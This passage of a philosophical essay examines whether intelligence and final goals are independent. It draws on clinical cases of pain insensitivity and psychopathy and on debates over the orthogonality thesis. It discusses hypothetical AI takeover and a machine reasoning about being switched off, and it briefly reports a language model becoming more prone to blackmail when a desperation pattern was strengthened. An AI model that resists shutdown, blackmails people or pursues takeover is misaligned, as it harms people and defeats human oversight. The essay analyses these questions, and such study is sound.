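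The obvious reply is that empathy involves both working out what someone feels and minding once you know. Autistic people typically have more trouble with the first, and many are very distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. Tom was sorry before he began to reason about letters, and that may be why he did so. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has also replied to Kennett that an autistic person's concern for rules and reasons may itself be emotional, because it comes from a strong need for order.

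Kennett could answer that a feeling may accompany respect for reasons without producing it, but we can't confirm this by studying people who have both the feeling and the respect. Her comparison shows that someone can be morally serious without easily sensing what other people feel, which makes the Vulcan doctor slightly more plausible. It doesn't show that the doctor could be morally serious with no feelings at all.

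### How far these cases reach

The four senses of grasping that suffering is bad come apart differently in each group.

| Group | Predicting pain and its effects | Using the word "bad" | Knowing what it is like | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Good, except from injuries with no visible reaction | Kept | Missing for bodily pain, kept for other suffering | Largely kept |
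| Pain asymbolia | Can usually tell when a stimulus becomes painful | Kept by some; reports conflict | Kept from before the injury, if they remember it | Lost for their own bodies; unclear for other people |
| Psychopathy | Often good | Mostly kept | Kept for pain, perhaps weak for fear | Weak for other people |
| Autism | Often harder when it depends on reading feelings | Kept | Kept | Kept |

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are the most useful group for thinking about Nadia, because they have never felt physical pain. But they have been lonely, frightened and bored, and any of these could have taught them what it is for an experience to be bad. The patients with asymbolia had felt ordinary pain for years before their brain injuries. Psychopaths still dislike toothache, and autistic people may suffer a great deal. Someone with both psychopathy and congenital insensitivity to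 pain would probably still get angry when a plan failed.

These people also have human brains, so a patient who has never felt pain may be relying on the same valence signals as other people when she winces at a gymnast's fall. An emotionless reasoner might have only the judgment that the gymnast's pain is bad. Nobody in these studies had only that judgment, so we can't learn from them whether the judgment alone would make someone help.

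## What follows for the independence of intelligence and goals

If the orthogonality thesis is true, engineers can't assume that a very intelligent machine will end up wanting to help people regardless of the goals they give it. They would have much less reason to worry about those goals if judging that suffering is bad were enough to make any intelligent being try to prevent it.

### What Bostrom claimed

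Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine far cleverer than any human could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

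Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whether or not the ends are sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather have a tooth out without anaesthetic next Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on this, because the man could still be brilliant at working out how to get what he wants.

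Unsurprisingly, intelligence in this sense doesn't *include* having good goals. But the thesis isn't true by definition, because getting better at prediction and planning might still *cause* a mind to change its goals, much as learning to read music might cause someone to love Bach.

The Humean view would help Bostrom here, because if beliefs alone never motivate, no discovery could force a new goal on a machine. But he gives three reasons why he doesn't need that view. Even if the belief that suffering is bad does motivate by itself, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrode it. Or the machine might be extremely intelligent, in his sense, and never form the belief, perhaps because it lacked a faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. Or engineers might build something so alien that it had no beliefs or desires in our sense and still steered the world towards a goal. Many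 rationalists could accept all of this. Korsgaard, for instance, could call such machines irrational without denying that somebody might build one.

### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People have used the thesis to make at least three claims:

- *Possibility*: for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- *No extra difficulty*: such an agent would be no harder to build, and no worse at thinking, than the goal itself requires.
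- *Likelihood*: the intelligent machines that people actually build are likely to have strange or harmful goals, because intelligence does almost nothing to determine goals.

Bostrom claims only that a very intelligent machine could have whatever goal we liked, and he notes that giving it that goal might not be easy in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. For example, a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He sets aside such goals, along with goals about the agent's own intelligence, and considers what someone would have to believe to deny the narrower version.

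If no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips, then a rich society that spent a million years trying to build an agent with that goal would fail, even if a powerful being had threatened to destroy everybody unless they succeeded. Armstrong finds this an extraordinarily strong claim, and it does seem hard to believe for such a simple goal.

The strong form of the thesis goes further, claiming that wanting something for its own sake adds no difficulty to getting it. Arbital gives the example of aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still remember to eat. On the strong thesis, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be, without its mind being twisted or defective. Some goals are still impossible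 for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The story about the aliens leaves a gap, because we would want the money and could say what it was for. A rationalist may suspect that a mind could go on wanting paperclips for no further reason only by not thinking about how pointless they were, and that this habit would make it worse at thinking about other things. A paperclip machine would then be possible, but it could never be as clever as we would be if we were working for the aliens. Arbital's article accepts that this would refute the claim that there is no extra difficulty.

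We can't infer from either claim what machines people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for arguing that something is possible and then talking as though they had shown it to be likely. In a small poll by its author, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, though some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. The post attributes the confusion partly to the word "orthogonal", which many people understand as "uncorrelated".

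Counting possible minds also doesn't help predict what goals AI systems will have. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, and Arbital points out that a claim about what *no* mind is like has that many chances to be false. This is some reason to believe that very strange goals are possible. But nobody builds an AI system by picking a mind at random, just as nobody writes a book by picking letters at random, which is why nearly all printed books make sense even though nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish.

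### Some goal, but no particular goal

If a chooser must rank its options, as the umbrella example suggested, every intelligent agent has some values. Someone might conclude that intelligence isn't independent of values.

But needing some goal doesn't determine which goal an agent has, just as a book has to be in some language but not in any particular one. Armstrong says in a footnote that he has to assume his agents have goals. His informal test is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. A valueless reasoner would fail this test. If no such reasoner could think well, we would have to remove the point for high intelligence and no goals from Bostrom's graph, but the sand counter and the paperclip machine would stay on it.

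Much the same is true if agents need feelings. If Kant was right that nothing can move a being to act without feeling, no emotionless reasoner could pursue paperclips or anything else. But a machine that could feel might delight in every new paperclip and grieve over every lost one. People take pleasure in stamp collections, other people's misfortunes and proofs about prime numbers, so a capacity for pleasure doesn't seem to limit goals very much. Whether valuing needs feeling therefore matters much more for whether the paperclip machine would have an inner life than for whether it would make paperclips.

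### Caring about truth

A reasoner that didn't care whether its beliefs were true would soon be bad at predicting anything. So intelligence may require at least one value, a concern for truth, and a mind with this value might acquire related ones, such as curiosity or honesty.

Clippy, the imaginary paperclip maximiser, would certainly have a use for true beliefs. Suppose it has time to work only one of two mines. The northern mine has an even chance of containing enough iron for 1,000,000 paperclips, and otherwise contains none. The southern mine will yield 600,000 for certain. The northern mine is worth 500,000 paperclips on average, so without more information Clippy should choose the southern one. If it could first survey the northern mine, it would dig there when there was iron and go south when there wasn't, and it could expect

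0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 600,000 = 800,000 paperclips.

The survey is worth up to 200,000 paperclips, so Clippy has an excellent reason to study geology, even though it isn't curious about rocks. Arbital argues that the same applies to science in general. Anyone who thinks Clippy would be at a disadvantage without pure curiosity must think they know a better way to make paperclips than Clippy does, but a sufficiently intelligent Clippy would know that way too.

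An agent can value truth purely as a means, and doing so doesn't make it honest. A poker player, for example, needs accurate beliefs about the cards to bluff well. Even if every intelligent mind had to value truth for its own sake, it could also value paperclips. The requirement would exclude only goals that depend on believing something false. A machine whose final goal was to believe that the sun goes round the earth might become very good at avoiding contrary evidence, but it would have trouble with tasks that require accurate astronomy, such as sending a probe to Mars.

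Low intelligence also limits which goals an agent can have. The LessWrong discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* includes the claim that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis fails because some goals don't fit into a world-model that is too simple. For example, an agent that has no idea what an ecosystem is can't try to protect one. This seems true, but it rules out only unintelligent agents with complicated goals, an exception Bostrom had already allowed for. It doesn't rule out the intelligent agents with simple goals that people who worry about AI have in mind.

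Perhaps a machine could acquire values from *working* towards its goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" protects the final goal but argues that it does much less to protect the way an agent pursues that goal. If Clippy has to buy iron from people for years, it may learn to keep its promises. But if it kept them only to get more iron, it would stop once it no longer needed the sellers.

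### Feeling pain and caring about others

Pearce claimed that Clippy could not understand agony and remain indifferent to it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post from 2023, makes a similar claim about pleasure. The author thinks that if you had an overwhelming urge to make paperclips and then experienced pleasure, you would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips. The author is about 85 per cent confident that moral realism is true and thinks the orthogonality thesis is roughly as likely to be true as false.

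This does not seem to apply to an emotionless reasoner, which has never experienced pleasure, but the post offers three replies. A machine clever enough to take over the world might have to be conscious, or it might work out that pleasure is good without feeling any. It might also decide to try pleasure, just as we would probably want to find out what "shmeasure" was like if many aliens told us it was the only good thing in the universe.

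We might try pleasure for ourselves, but Clippy has a reason not to. Arbital's article gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. If Clippy expects that pleasure would make it lose interest in paperclips, it will refuse pleasure for the same kind of reason and only read the reports of people who have felt it.

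Suppose Clippy tries pleasure and pain anyway, and discovers that it minds pain. It now has a reason to protect itself from pain. But psychopaths mind their own pain too, so this wouldn't automatically give Clippy a reason to protect anybody else. The post's author anticipates this objection and appeals to Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and other people is arbitrary. The author thinks a fully rational mind would see this and act on it. On this view, clever psychopaths may not have followed the argument, or may be too weak-willed to do what they have most reason to do.

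If Parfit's argument works, though, the ability to feel pain adds little, because an emotionless reasoner could also follow the argument once it had learned from other people that pain is bad for those who have it. If the argument doesn't work, feeling pain only gives Clippy a second thing to care about, its own comfort. Although the people whose land it used would probably disagree, the author thinks that even this might not be a disaster, since a machine that enjoyed itself enormously would at least produce a lot of pleasure.

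### Revising a bad goal

A machine that reasoned well about everything would presumably reason well about goals. In 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that people who fear a superintelligent AI overlook this. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out their argument and answers it.

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine is supposed to outwit us because it surpasses us in virtually every field, but the claim that it could have any goal concerns only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to get what one wants. They argue that a machine that surpassed us in virtually every field would also surpass us in ethics, so it would realise that killing everybody to make paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal. They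 imagine a superintelligent machine that plays Go and is supposed to be able to think that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why it couldn't also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström agrees that Clippy could have the thought, but he doubts that it would change its goal as a result. Suppose Clippy considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and while it is still a paperclip maximiser, its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake.

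He gives one case in which an agent has reason to change its final goal. A more powerful machine captures Clippy and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If Clippy refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If Clippy obeys, its captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Clippy works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and immediately rewrites its goal, because the change serves the goal it already has.

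The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard and use a more fundamental one. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to make paperclips. In the same paper he admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a stable final goal, which is what his critics doubt.

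Häggström's treatment of moral words is less convincing. He suggests that when the Go machine considers whether killing everybody has "negative utility", the phrase means "fewer wins at Go", so the machine correctly concludes that killing everybody doesn't have negative utility. But the machine could surely find out what *we* mean, as Nadia could work out what follows from two different systems of badness. Häggström gives a better reply a little later. If we define negative utility as a fall in the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can agree that killing everybody would have negative utility and ask why that should matter to a Go player.

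Häggström thinks that question has an answer that would move every intelligent machine only if three claims are true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it will be moved to follow it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If each claim had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the combination would have a one in eight chance. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Sinhababu, a realist and a Humean, accepts the first claim and would reject the third.

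Even the full combination might not protect us. If objective morality turned out to require producing as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Two other philosophers challenge the assumption that final goals are stable. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a machine may change its final goal as it learns to understand the world. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen argues that a machine with a complicated goal would have to reason about the goal to learn what it was, and that this reasoning could turn out to be ethical. Both may be right about some machines, including some that people are likely to build, but to refute the possibility claim they would have to be right about all machines. A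 machine with a simple goal like Clippy's has much less to work out than one that must discover what its designers meant by "human flourishing".

Häggström pictures a machine's goal moving around as the machine reflects, until it settles, an idea he credits to Armstrong. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a middle ground, with a few dozen places where goals tend to settle. Designers would then have to make sure that a machine started near a good one.

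### Values that develop along with intelligence

Some critics think that a mind's values and its intelligence grow together, so we can't simply replace its values with others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the fact that living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves. Natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill them. For example, an animal can spit out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. These mechanisms do much the same job as valence signals, and Heylighen thinks that an animal's intelligence depends on having a huge number of them.

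Heylighen argues that a mind without such mechanisms would face the *frame problem* of having far too many possibilities to consider. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a list of 10,000 words would have 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, more than any computer could score. It avoids this by going straight to plausible continuations, and it learned what is plausible from people, whose writing is full of their values. If asked how to make as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose using human flesh, because nothing it has read makes that a sensible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a machine with one overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider.

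A mind can't examine everything, as the selection problem in mathematics showed, but a sense of what is relevant doesn't determine a goal. An arsonist and a fire inspector look round a warehouse and notice the same things, such as dry timber, a draught from the loading door and a blocked sprinkler. They have the same knowledge of how buildings burn but want opposite results. Chess programs are another difficulty for Heylighen, because they narrow their search by scoring positions, and those scores still serve the single rigid goal of winning. He could reply that chess is a small, closed world and that nobody has shown the method works in a large one.

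Heylighen's description of language models also seems too reassuring. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation in one of their models, it became more likely to blackmail someone. A model's continuations can evidently include harmful plans, and human writing contains many examples of blackmail. Heylighen also denies that a single utility function could summarise a model's values, but Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. This doesn't mean that language models have goals like Clippy's. Learning from human text probably makes some goals much more likely than others, and Heylighen is right that anybody who treats all goals as equally likely ignores this.

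*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reaches a different conclusion from a similar starting point. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that if minds had to compete, reflect and improve themselves, a goal like paperclips wouldn't survive, and minds that valued intelligence itself would win.

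Part of the argument is that even a simple goal takes work to keep. For example, when astronomers decided in 2006 that Pluto isn't a planet, a collector who wanted to own a piece of every planet would have had to work out whether he still wanted his piece of Pluto. A mind with a goal about paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as it discovered new physics. According to the post, this work is a burden that a rival that cared only about becoming more capable wouldn't have.

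In a long competition, even a small loss of resources could be decisive. Suppose two machines grow at the same rate, except that one loses 1 per cent of its resources every year to maintaining its goal. After 10 years, it has 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of what its rival has. After 100 years it has about 37 per cent, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. If maintaining an odd goal does use up resources in this way, the claim that such a goal adds no difficulty is false, at least in a world with this kind of competition. But the figure of 1 per cent is invented, and nobody knows whether the true one would be larger or close to zero. A mind that valued intelligence would also have to decide what counted as intelligence when its concepts changed, so it might lose a similar share of its resources.

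Timing also matters, because a machine that was ahead after ten years might get rid of its rivals and then make paperclips for as long as it liked. The post concedes this but answers that a ruler of the galaxy would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for surprises. That gives it a reason to stay intelligent, but not to give up paperclips. A commenter added that intelligence doesn't always win. Ants do very well, and machines that were easy to make and copied themselves quickly might beat clever ones by sheer numbers.

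Both sides accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible. They disagree about which minds would last in a competitive world, and what they would lose by keeping their goals. If the post is right, we should expect fewer paperclip maximisers, though minds that valued only intelligence might not treat us any better.

### Cooperation without kindness

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks it obvious that a mind could have almost any goal, but he complains that "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, also assume that every goal is equally likely in a machine people have selected for intelligence. Nobody has said what the range of goals is or how to measure likelihood across it. He also can't imagine a world full of geniuses, each with one silly goal, who never notice that they would all do better if they stopped undercutting one another.

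Steven Byrnes replied in *Response to nostalgebraist* that they could notice this and cooperate without becoming kind, as companies often do. A firm doesn't care about its supplier's profits for their own sake, but it signs contracts, checks audited accounts and puts money in escrow, and it keeps its word because a bad reputation is expensive. Advanced machines might cooperate better than companies can, or even agree to build a joint successor and hand everything over to it. Byrnes also points to highly successful sociopaths as something close to proof that intelligence doesn't require compassion. They are a good example, though they still have human brains and many other human motives.

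Byrnes agrees with the critics that not all goals are equally likely, but he holds that if nothing in a machine's code or training tends to produce kindness, we should expect it not to be kind. Kindness could arise in such a machine only by coincidence, or by the machine reasoning its way to it from nothing. He finds the coincidence absurd and, as an anti-realist about morality, doesn't believe the reasoning is possible. A rationalist would object that he rules out the reasoning too quickly.

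Byrnes says that this is "a very big 'if'". Training on human writing might tend to produce kindness, and so might the efforts of developers who want it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways in which intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. The simplest is that most developers don't want to wipe out the world, and decent machines may be about as easy to build as any others. Another is that a machine might be unable to model social life well without acquiring some real sense of responsibility. Byrnes works mainly on a different kind of system, which learns from rewards as the brain does, and he thinks kindness would *not* appear in it by default. To settle such questions, we would have to look at particular designs and training methods rather than rely on general arguments about possible minds.

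### The positions on the emotionless reasoner compared

Each position on feeling and motivation has different consequences for the three claims, and most of them leave likelihood open.

| Position | Possibility: could a highly intelligent agent have almost any goal? | No extra difficulty: is it no harder than the goal requires? | Likelihood: should we expect strange or harmful goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
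| Humean: reasoning alone never motivates | Yes; understanding can't by itself supply or remove a final goal | Probably; no discovery pushes against the goal by itself | Depends on which desires designers and training produce |
| Rationalist: recognising a reason can motivate | Yes, if an agent can plan well without recognising reasons; otherwise no | Doubtful; the agent may need a blind spot | Less, if people build agents that reason well about what to do |
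| Kant: a being without feeling is indifferent to everything | Only for agents that can feel | No for an unfeeling machine; designers would have to add feeling | Depends on what the machine enjoys |
| Smithies: desire needs feeling, but action doesn't | Yes; without feeling, it would pursue the goal but not want it | Feeling adds no difficulty unless we insist on real desire | Left open |
| Chalmers: a being can value things without feeling | Yes, with or without feeling | Feeling adds no difficulty | Left open |
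| Pearce: nobody who understands agony can be indifferent to it | Yes for a "narrow" intelligence; no for one that fully understands suffering | No, if the agent must understand suffering and still cause it | Depends on which kind people build |
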